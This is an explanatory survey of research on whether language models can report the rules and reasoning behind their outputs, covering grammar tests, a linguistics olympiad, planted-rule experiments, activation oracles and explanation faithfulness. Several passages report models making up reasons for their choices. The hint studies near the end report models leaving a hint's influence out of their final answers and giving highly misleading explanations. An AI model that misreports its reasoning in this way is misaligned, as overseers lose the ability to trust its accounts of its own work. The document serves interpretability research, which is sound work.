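Gemma 4 has a gap of −0.062, so it did better when asked than on the probability test. The table suggests that this is because post-training lowered its score on the probability test, not because the model is unusually good at putting its grammar into words. That score fell by 9.5 points, far more than in any other family, while its score when asked fell by only about two. For example, the base model gave "Many details remain" a higher probability than "Many details remains", but the post-trained model did the reverse.

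Across all languages, 14.5 per cent of pairs went from right to wrong in this way and 2.9 per cent went from wrong to right. The English pairs that Gemma 4 lost were mostly simple. A common trap in such tests is a noun between subject and verb that differs in number from the subject, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are", but 37 of the 43 lost pairs contain no such noun. Post-training mainly overturned weak judgements, as the base model's median margin was 5.0 on the lost pairs and 8.0 on the ones that stayed right. Part of the drop might also come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text but placed the same sentences inside a chat format for the post-trained models.

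The gap also depends on the language. In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, the post-trained models averaged only 62.5 per cent by probability, so there was little hidden knowledge to find. In the seven languages with the most text, the gap was 22.8 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 3.8 for the largest. Larger models seem better at reporting what their probabilities already reflect, at least in major languages.

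Even the probability test's measure of what a model has learned can change with the text placed before each sentence. When Chen and Jumelet added a short statement in the same language, such as "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch" ("This is a sentence in German"), the average for post-trained models rose from 78.3 to 80.6 per cent. The languages with little text gained the most.

### What a wrong answer means

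Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already argued that asking a model about grammar adds another task. Besides favouring the right verb, the model has to interpret a question about language, apply its grammar to a quoted sentence and report the result in the required form. A model that fails may lack the grammar, or it may have the grammar and fail at one of these other steps.

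Their simplest comparison uses the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase in a question asking which word is most likely to come next, and measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. If the model reported its own predictions perfectly, the two sets of probabilities would be identical.

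Hu and Levy compared the probabilities that six models of the time assigned to text with the models' answers to questions, on tasks that ranged from completing a sentence to judging grammar. The direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results, and the answers matched them less closely as the questions moved further from next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance improved when they saw both sentences of a pair instead of judging each one separately with "yes" or "no".

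Chen and Jumelet's results for base models fit this account. The smallest Gemma 3 base model, which had not been trained to answer questions, had a gap of 47 points in the seven major languages. Post-training halved the gap, but languages with large gaps beforehand tended to have large gaps afterwards. Chen and Jumelet infer that the difficulty begins during the original training on text.

Linguists make a similar distinction between people's competence and their performance. Someone who knows English may still say "the keys to the cabinet is" when tired, so a slip does not prove that they lack competence. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the comparison. He argues that a person can correct the slip given more time, but more time does not help a language model, so its errors show what it has failed to learn. Hu and Levy answer that we can find a model's competence in its probabilities and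 its performance in its answers to questions. They add that models can correct some errors if they write out their reasoning first. Katzir's argument has since become harder to defend, because many current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer.

The dispute matters in practice because companies can withhold a model's word probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option of getting arbitrary word probabilities from one of its models. Without these probabilities, outsiders can only ask the model about its grammar, and they may underestimate what it has learned.

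### Right answers from another source

A correct answer also does not show how the model produced it. The model may have used the same knowledge that it uses to write, or it may have relied on something else, perhaps the many discussions of correct English in its training data.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate these possibilities in 21 open models. They compared each model with another whose internal knowledge was nearly identical. Suppose models A and B agree on most pairs, but A gives "remain" a much higher probability than "remains" while B makes them almost equal. If A's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should follow those probabilities more closely than B's. Both of the usual tests gave high accuracy, but Song and colleagues found no evidence that a model's answers followed its own probabilities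 more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that this is a null result, so there may still be a link too weak for the method to detect. The paper argues that, if the result is right, models use different knowledge to judge sentences than to generate them. The judgements could still be part of what a model has learned about language, but they would be poor evidence about how it writes.

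The pairs in Chen and Jumelet's study test only agreement between a subject and a verb or participle, which is a small part of any grammar. The researchers also switched off the "thinking" mode of the models that have one, so the gap might be smaller when a model can reason before it answers.

Above all, a model that chooses sentence 1 has not stated a rule. Asking it for the rule would not help much, because it can recite "a verb agrees with its subject in number" from a grammar guide in its training data. To test whether a model can work out a rule and state it, an examiner needs a language with no grammar guide in that data.

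### An olympiad for unfamiliar languages

In a typical International Linguistics Olympiad problem, secondary-school students get some sentences in a little-known language with their translations. They have to work out the grammar and translate new sentences in both directions. They also have to explain the rules they found, using ordinary school terms such as "suffix" and "consonant".

In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave language models the five individual problems of the 2026 Olympiad before the contest published them. The problems covered the spelling of Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour terms in Yélî Dnye, word order and sentence structure in Iquito, family relationships in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo. Members of the Olympiad's jury graded the solutions of five of the systems without knowing which system had written which. They used the students'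 marking scheme, which gives separate points for each rule a contestant identifies. The table compares the jury's marks with an automatic score that counts only the answers, both out of 100.

| System | Jury | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Four mid-size open models combined | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Winner of an open competition for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
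| Eleventh place in that competition | 2.5 | 14.6 |

A gold medal required 70.0 points and a silver medal 58.4. Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among the 255 contestants, of whom 14 won gold, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* page. Earlier studies had found that even the strongest models did badly on such problems. The organisers left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its data-retention terms, so the score of 79.5 may understate what models could do by then.

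The combined score for the open models is generous because, for each task, the organisers compared the four models' answers with the official solutions and kept the best one. Most of the chosen answers came from Gemma 4, which had picked the correct sentence of a pair 82 per cent of the time in Chen and Jumelet's test.

These languages were unfamiliar but not completely unknown to the models. Wikipedia has at least a short article on each, and the models could answer many multiple-choice questions about where people speak them. To test whether this knowledge helped, Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background from the problems and ran seven models again. Only the scores on Yélî Dnye fell clearly, by about six points on average. Its name contains a clue to one of the questions, which depends on the word "dnye", meaning "language".

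The small-model competition shows how a system can get some answers right without having the rules. Translating from Komnzo into English was the easiest task for the top ten entries, but they all scored zero when translating from English into Komnzo. Recognising a few word stems may be enough to guess an English sentence, but writing a correct Komnzo verb requires the right prefixes and suffixes. The entries' explanations were even weaker. When the organisers looked for a second explanation to send to the jury, many of those they read were boilerplate or the same sentence repeated.

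### How the jury judged the explanations

Sánchez and colleagues report one combined mark for each problem, so the published totals do not show how much of the 79.5 came from correct rules and how much from correct answers. Comparing the jury's marks with the automatic score gives a partial indication. They were about four points higher for the two strongest systems and about 13 lower for the other three. The organisers attribute this partly to the strong systems' explanations, which earned marks from the jury that the automatic score could not give. The automatic score also gives credit for partly correct words, which favours weak systems.

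The jury noticed that a model's explanations could contradict each other from one task to the next. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini first claimed that the language forms its nouns for objects by doubling colour words. When a later task asked directly how the colour words are formed, Gemini correctly explained that some come from doubling and others from a comparison. It could find the rule but had not used it in its earlier explanations.

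The organisers' procedure probably contributed to these contradictions. Students write one explanation for a whole problem, whereas the models had to explain each task separately. A student who had to start again for every question might also be inconsistent. Still, a model that applied one grammar throughout should have described it similarly each time.

Other errors are harder to blame on the procedure. None of the models identified the "-a-" that marks the more distant past in Komnzo verbs, though some students did. Gemini also divided the Komnzo words "nznästh" and "zwäsath" incorrectly, taking the stem meaning "call" to be "-näs-" instead of "-s-". Because "-näs-" does not occur in the second word, Gemini invented a sound change to explain the missing "n". The resulting rule fits both words, much as Quine's two grammars fit the same English, but it is more complicated than the correct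 one and would probably fail on new verbs.

The models sometimes gave an example where the jury wanted a rule. For Iquito, they would quote one past-tense verb and one future-tense verb without naming the tense suffixes, which earned no marks. The weaker systems also hedged. The competition's winning entry wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" follows the subject, although it always does in the data. It also called "th" a suffix in the Komnzo "thafa", although those letters come first.

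Students and models had trouble with many of the same things. Sánchez and colleagues ranked the criteria in the marking scheme by how many students met each one, then by how many models did, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.57. Students were more likely to find one compact analysis that covered the whole problem, while the models tended to reason from one task to the next.

High marks for the rules would not show that a model had used them to translate, because the jury checked only whether each rule was true of the language. The prompt asked for the answer first and the explanation afterwards, so a model could translate in one way and describe another. Strong models generate reasoning before they answer, but the companies behind the two medal-level models do not disclose all of it. It is easier to check whether a model uses the rule it states when experimenters have trained it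 to follow a rule they chose.

### Translating from a grammar book

Researchers can also supply the rules, as in the Kanuri study, and see whether the model translates better. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, did this for Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua. A published grammar describes Kalamang in English and illustrates its points with translated sentences such as this one:

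| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
| Word by word | dog | already | fish + object marker | bite |

Aycock and colleagues split a grammar book into its example sentences and the rest, which is mostly explanation. They then asked models to translate after giving them the examples, the rest or the whole book. Most of the benefit came from the example sentences, whereas the explanations should have helped a great deal if the models translated by applying the stated rules.

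The example suggests why, since a reader can learn from it that "bal" means "dog", that the verb comes last and that "=at" marks the thing acted on, without reading a paragraph about objects. A few more sentences like it would confirm the pattern. For translation, the models seem to have learned mainly from examples, as the past-tense network did, even though their input also included the rules in plain English. A correct rule in a model's input may therefore have little effect on its output.

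Language models can follow rules from a description alone. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of invented languages to GPT-4o and several open models without giving any examples. They chose rules that conflict with the usual patterns of written text, so that a model could not succeed by imitating those patterns. They collected 50 outputs from each model for each rule. For each rule analysed so far, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, but the results varied widely between models.

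The two findings are compatible. A model may be able to apply a stated rule but still rely on examples when it has both. A short description of an invented language is also easier to apply than a whole grammar book. The models in both experiments were weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, which worked out much of the grammar of five languages from examples alone. A stronger model might make better use of the explanations in the Kalamang book, but it might also need them less.

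## Rules planted by experimenters and asked for back

Nobody knows exactly what French grammar a language model has learned, so nobody can check the model's account of it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing a rule themselves. They train a model on examples that follow the rule, or put such examples in its input, without stating the rule. Once the model handles new examples correctly, they ask it what rule it is using and compare its answer with the rule they chose.

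The doubt Quine raised with his two grammars remains, because the model may have learned a different rule that fits the same examples. Suppose every example marked "true" contains the word "lizard" and no other example does. The model might have learned to look for that word, or it might look for any reptile. If it looks for any reptile, the examiner will mark it wrong for stating that rule faithfully and right for answering, unfaithfully, "contains the word *lizard*".

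### Simple rules about five words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced ArticulateRules, an early test of this kind. It has 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word *lizard*" and "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits, such as "song rome rain snow paris", and the label is "True" or "False". After reading a few dozen labelled strings, the model has to label a new one, choose between two statements of the rule, or state the rule in its own words.

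The researchers first checked that the models could classify the strings. They also altered some strings, for example by replacing "paris" with "parisian", to detect models using a rule that was only nearly right. For each model, they then picked the three types of rule on which it classified ordinary strings best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those three. Ada, Babbage and Curie are smaller relatives of GPT-3.

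| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95.8 | 82.2 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Babbage | 91.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 classified almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on a small set of chosen examples. Its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on both ordinary and altered strings for ten types of rule, but it stated none of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct explanations of nine types and tested it on the tenth, rotating through all ten. Its score for stating the rule rose above zero for only three types.

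The researchers gave credit for an unexpected rule if it matched the model's behaviour on a wide range of strings, so a model that used the reptile rule and stated it would have passed. They acknowledged that a model might use the rule "contains the word *lizard* or *zyrpluk*", where *zyrpluk* is an invented word that no test would include. They also noted that a correct statement might just be the most likely continuation of the text.

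Most of this work was done by June 2023, and newer models do better. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means from objects of different shapes, colours and sizes. Two large Llama 3 models did better than GPT-4 at classifying the objects and stating the rule. Small models classified well when that was their only task, but did poorly when they also had to state the rule. People can have the same difficulty. In a 1977 study by Reber and Lewis, which the paper describes, people learned to recognise strings that followed an artificial grammar, but many of them could not explain their choices or gave irrelevant reasons.

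### Four tasks without written reasoning

In the ArticulateRules test, the labelled strings are still in the prompt when the model states the rule, so it can work out an answer from them without knowing how it classified anything. In a stricter test, the model learns the rule from examples during training and is then asked to state it without seeing them.

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a study posted online in 2026, experimenters fine-tuned two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The tasks ranged in difficulty from putting four to eight numbers in increasing order to giving the first move of a chess puzzle.

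A third task, subtracted table lookup, has a hidden step. The model sees one table that assigns a number to each of several Greek letters and another that assigns a colour to each number. It then gets two letters and must answer with a colour. Suppose α is 12, β is 5 and γ is 8.

| Letters | Numbers | Difference | Correct colour | Colour if the model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, β | 12 and 5 | 7 | blue | red |
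| α, γ | 12 and 8 | 4 | white | black |
| β, γ | 5 and 8 | 3 | green | yellow |

The instructions never mention subtraction, so the model has to learn it from the correct colours. Because the experimenters made new tables for every example, memorising "α and β give blue" would not help. They reasoned that a model could hardly succeed without computing the difference. This design makes it much less likely that the model has learned some other rule, and an explanation that leaves out the subtraction is almost certainly wrong.

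The last task was an invented game, Hot Square Capture. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square up, down or sideways. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only from a "hot" square. The board is coloured like a chequerboard, and the hot squares are all the squares of one colour.

Training improved the models' answers on all four tasks, but their explanations did not improve with their play in chess or Hot Square Capture. The models usually made up reasons. For example, one model claimed that a move is valid if "the square between the two pieces is a hot square", which is not a rule of the game. The models could explain only the sorting task, and even there they sometimes claimed to have used alphabetical order. They could also see the list they had just sorted when they justified an answer, so they could have inferred the rule from it.

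The experimenters had also tried a version of the lookup task in which the model had to add the numbers. The trained model often stated this rule correctly, but they later realised that it had guessed the rule about as often before any training. If it said "add the numbers" 40 times in 100 before training and 42 times afterwards, for example, at most two percentage points of its score could come from what it learned. Adding is an obvious thing to do with two numbers, but in the subtraction task that guess is wrong, so it cannot inflate the score.

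The experimenters also let the models write out their reasoning in Hot Square Capture and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play, but their written reasoning was incoherent or wrong about the rules. When asked for the rules afterwards, Llama gave false ones, and gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know them.

One reader objected that the models were small and had not been trained to reason. One of the experimenters replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. The reader then withdrew that part of the objection and found the results more surprising. Others still expected larger models to do better.

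The narrow training is a more serious problem. A model that had learned to sort lists often did notably worse when it had to insert a number into a sorted list. It may have learned something so specific that a question in another format could not elicit it. The chess result is the hardest to interpret, because long training on moves had damaged the models' ability to produce coherent text about chess. They might have been unable to explain a move even if they had learned the reason for it.

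### Facts and functions from scattered examples

Other experiments have succeeded without the training examples in the model's input. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The place was Paris, but no example said so. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and slightly altered the distances, so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised. They did this for five cities. When asked to name the hidden city, with no distances in the input and no written reasoning, the model was right 56 per cent of the time.

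They did the same with arithmetic functions, each named by a random string of letters. A model might learn from separate examples that a function turns 19 into 6, 20 into 6 and 21 into 7. It later has to define the function, in this case as "divide by 3 and round down". The models correctly defined most of the simple functions but had trouble with those that combined multiplication and addition.

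Treutlein and colleagues took guessing into account. They trained the model on 19 functions at once and measured how often it gave the definition of one function when asked about another. A model that picked among the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5 per cent of the time, so only a higher score counts as evidence of learning. They also tried functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are hard to guess, and the models did well on these too.

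The models did much worse when the functions had no names. Each training example showed three inputs and their outputs from one of two functions. The function in one example might subtract 1 from each number, and the function in the next might multiply each by 3. GPT-3.5 learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. When it had to pick the two functions from a list, it did poorly, though better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a name may help a model store what it has learned, and that it also shows the model what there is to learn.

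### Tendencies and preferences

A planted rule can also concern the model's own choices. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse decisions and then asked the models to describe themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the descriptions were significantly accurate, although the training examples contained no statement such as "this model likes risk". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues point out that the model may have some access to its tendencies, or the training may have given it both the habit of taking risks and the habit of calling itself a risk-taker.

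Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the internal change behind such descriptions. They trained one model to take risks and another to write insecure code. Then, for each behaviour, they added a single fixed list of numbers to the internal activity of a model without this training. This alone made the model describe itself as a risk-taker or a writer of insecure code about as often as the trained models did. The two lists had almost nothing in common, and neither worked well for the other behaviour. This suggests that the models acquired separate tendencies to describe themselves in certain ways, rather than a general ability to examine their own behaviour.

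Plunkett and colleagues planted something more detailed than a liking for risk. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and other characters were choosing loans or holidays. Each option had five attributes, and the experimenters drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

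score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Each *ω* is a weight and each *o* is the option's value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 80, and two flats differ only in these attributes. The first scores 0.9 for area and 0.2 for light, which gives −54 + 16 = −38. The second scores 0.3 and 0.6, which gives −18 + 48 = 30, so Macbeth chooses the second flat. The model receives 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

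The models might not have learned exactly the planted weights, so the experimenters had each model make new choices and calculated the weights that best explained them. They then compared these weights with the ones the model reported. The table shows the correlation between the two sets.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
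| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that common sense about flats and loans would not have produced accurate reports. The correlations in the second row are real but modest, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation. The extra training used different characters from the test, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also improved reports of preferences that nobody had planted, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. However, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour also changes that behaviour, and that one of its models afterwards partly described how it had behaved before the training.

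A model can report how much an attribute matters without knowing at what value its decision would change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models knew this by asking them for changes that would reverse their own decisions. In his summary, Mayne gives the example of a patient whom a model considers at high risk of heart disease. If the model would switch to "low risk" once the patient's blood pressure fell from 135 to 110, the best answer is 110, because that is the smallest change that works. The models usually proposed changes much larger than necessary. When they were asked for the smallest change, most of their proposals were too small to alter the decision.

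### Which rules come back

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that models state the rules they would have guessed anyway. This fits the sorting task and explains the apparent success with added lookup, but it cannot explain x + 883 or the random weights, which the models would not have guessed.

A reader of the trained-games study suggested another explanation. A model might learn a rule either as a trait of the assistant it plays or as a habit of matching patterns. Plenty of text describes people who like risk, so a model that learns to choose risky lotteries could infer that it is playing such a person. But hardly any text describes someone who turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so a model trained to do this would learn only the habit and have no trait to report.

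This fits the experiments on risk and insecure code, and perhaps those on Macbeth's preferences among flats. It does not fit City 50337, because the city's being Paris is not a trait of the assistant. In all these successes, the answer may be a fact about something the model can already describe, such as a city, an arithmetic function or a buyer's preferences, whereas in the lookup task the model has to report a step in its own calculation. But Hot Square Capture also has rules that would fit in a sentence or two, and the models failed to state those.

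Model size is probably not the whole explanation. Bozoukov and colleagues got accurate reports of risk-taking from a model with nine billion weights, about as many as the smaller model in the games study. The training data also differed. Treutlein and colleagues trained on many functions or cities at once and varied the wording, while the games study deliberately trained its models on narrow data. None of these studies changed one condition at a time, so the evidence that guessing can inflate scores is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of the real successes. Training one model on both added and subtracted lookup, with narrow and varied examples, would help separate the explanations.

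### Playing well without stating the rule

If a model uses the rule it states, it should generally perform better when that rule is correct. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Hero's Journey*, a set of text games. In one game, the player has to find the weapon that defeats a guardian. The weapon's size depends on the guardian's class, and its colour depends on the guardian's role. The player has to work out these rules from accounts of earlier fights.

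A few accounts might fit several rules. If a "ranger" with the role of "prophet" falls to a large red weapon, and a "captain" with the role of "chirurgeon" falls to a short purple one, either class or role could determine the colour. The researchers therefore always included enough accounts to identify the intended rule, such as fights in which the class changed and the role stayed the same. They scored each player's efficiency as follows:

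efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of attempts needed to try every possibility and *t* is the number the player used. With nine possible weapons, a player scores 1 for succeeding at the first attempt, 0.25 at the third and 0 at the ninth. The researchers multiplied this score by the success rate. They also asked the players to describe the rule, and another model marked the descriptions from 0 to 2.

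Across six models and eight types of game, the correlation between describing the rule and playing efficiently was 0.54. Among people it was 0.85, but only seven took part, so the comparison is rough. In the games that required finding a hidden step or the right order of steps, the models' correlation was only 0.36 and could have been due to chance.

Some models played fairly efficiently while scoring almost nothing for their descriptions, and did better than people who had also missed the rule. The researchers found signs that these models used a simpler method that does not require learning the rule, which would explain why they could not state it. When the accounts mention only a few weapons, a player can often win by trying one of those. In one game, the models' scores rose and fell with the success rate of that strategy as the researchers added accounts, even though the rule was becoming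 easier to identify.

### Hints that change the answer

In the experiments so far, someone asked the model for its rule. Tests with planted hints examine whether a model mentions what influenced it when nobody asks. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The experimenters start with questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change. Another model then reads the written reasoning and checks whether it acknowledges the hint's influence:

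acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

If hints change the answers to 50 of 200 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 50, the acknowledgement rate is 40 per cent. The other 150 questions do not count, because the hints had no influence to acknowledge.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reasoning models often failed to mention such hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often five open models acknowledged hints in their written thinking and in their final answers.

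| Model | In the thinking (%) | In the final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |

The high figures for the thinking are not very surprising, because the hint is in the model's input and the model only has to repeat it. In the lookup task, a model had to describe a step that no text had stated. The models differ far more in their final answers. Someone who read only the final answers would learn about the hint most of the time from Qwen3.5-27B and never from GPT-OSS-120B.

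*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found the same pattern in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the thinking mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Only the final answer mentioned it in 0.5 per cent, and neither did in 11.8 per cent. The paper identified mentions by keyword, which may overstate how often the thinking discloses the hint's influence, because a model can mention a hint, state that it is ignoring it and still give the answer the hint suggests.

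## Whether a model knows its own workings better than an observer

GPT-4o could report roughly how much weight it gave to floor area when choosing as Macbeth, but the experimenters also calculated that weight from its choices. Another model with access to those choices might have been able to do the same. An accurate self-description therefore doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

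A system has *privileged access* if it knows something about its own workings that an outside observer could not learn from its behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, since people know they are hungry without watching themselves eat. A language model's correct self-description is evidence of privileged access only if an outsider with the same behavioural data would describe the model less accurately.

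### A rival with the same data

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. In tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did.

The model could have this advantage without knowing how it reaches its answers. For example, if asked whether its answer to a sum would be even, it could work out the answer internally and check, which the second model cannot do for it. It could then predict its answer without any knowledge of the rule it follows. To find out whether models can describe the process itself, researchers need to ask them about their internals.

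### Training a model to describe its internals

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked three types of question about a model and used a separate procedure to get the correct answers for each.

- **What does a feature respond to?** If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The training descriptions came from a public collection that language models had written after looking at text on which each feature was active.
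- **What would an internal change do?** The model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace part of its internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, perhaps to "Italy".
- **Which part of the input mattered?** The model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers remove the hint, run the model again and record whether the answer changes.

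They then trained "explainer" models to give these answers without running the procedures. To ask about a feature, they inserted its list of numbers into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go. Because this training changes the explainer, a model that explained itself was explaining a frozen copy from before the training.

The table shows how well different explainers described Llama 3.1 8B. For features left out of training, another model scored each description against the one in the collection. The last column gives scores on a harder test, which uses Llama's whole internal activity at a word and measures how well a description predicts where similar activity occurs. Both scores are out of 100.

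| Explainer | Single features | Whole activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its post-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

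Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen and the larger Llama, but no better than its predecessor on either test. When Li and colleagues repeated the first test on Gemma 2 9B, the post-trained version described the base model's features much better than the base model did, scoring 57.1 against 43.5.

For the other two types of question, the researchers compared only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The figures are the percentages of predictions that were completely right.

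| Model explained | Question | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | By itself, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Internal change | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Internal change | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Removing the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removing the hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, but only after training. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in just 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

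The results on internal changes depend less on reading internal activity than they may seem to. When Li and colleagues hid the inserted activity from Qwen and trained it on the rest of the question, it still got 59.9 per cent right. Llama scored lower with the activity visible, so much of Qwen's lead probably came from information about how it tends to answer such questions.

### Activation oracles

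This kind of explainer answers only the types of question it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a wider range of questions about a network's activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network produces at one point while processing a text. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as usually a further-trained copy of the model under study. The oracle receives the activations in reserved positions in its prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English.

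One training question, quoted in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, is whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle must answer from the activations because it never sees the text. In other examples, it must produce the words that came before or after the point where an activation was taken. These examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. According to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, they account for about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples.

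Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles matched or beat earlier methods at uncovering what other training had put into a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate replication in which an oracle was right 84 to 92.5 per cent of the time on three types of classification it had not been trained on, such as identifying a text's language. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

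### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Li and colleagues could grade explanations only where another procedure supplied the right answer. Ordinary explanations, such as a model's reasons for a diagnosis, have no such answer to compare them with. Mayne, Kang and colleagues instead measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026).

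Suppose a model decides that a patient does not have heart disease and explains that he has no chest pain during exercise. A second model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who is identical except that exercise does cause him chest pain. It predicts the first model's answer for this patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation is faithful, it should help. The score is the normalised gain:

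normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right about 800 of 1,000 altered cases without explanations and 860 with them, the explanations add 60 correct predictions out of a possible 200, a score of 30 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score means they make prediction worse.

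Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. To avoid implausible cases, they took the altered cases from the same datasets, with at most two details changed. Explanations from all 18 models tested helped the five predictors, with normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas.

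A perfect score was not always possible, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3 32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8 per cent. The actual score was 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall from 100 per cent had other causes.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

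An explanation can allow good predictions and still give the wrong cause, as with the mail filter and the word "invoice". A high normalised gain is therefore better evidence that an explanation is useful than that it is faithful.

### Explanations written by someone else

The predictors might also have benefited from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in per cent, averaged over three models in each family. They calculated the differences before rounding.

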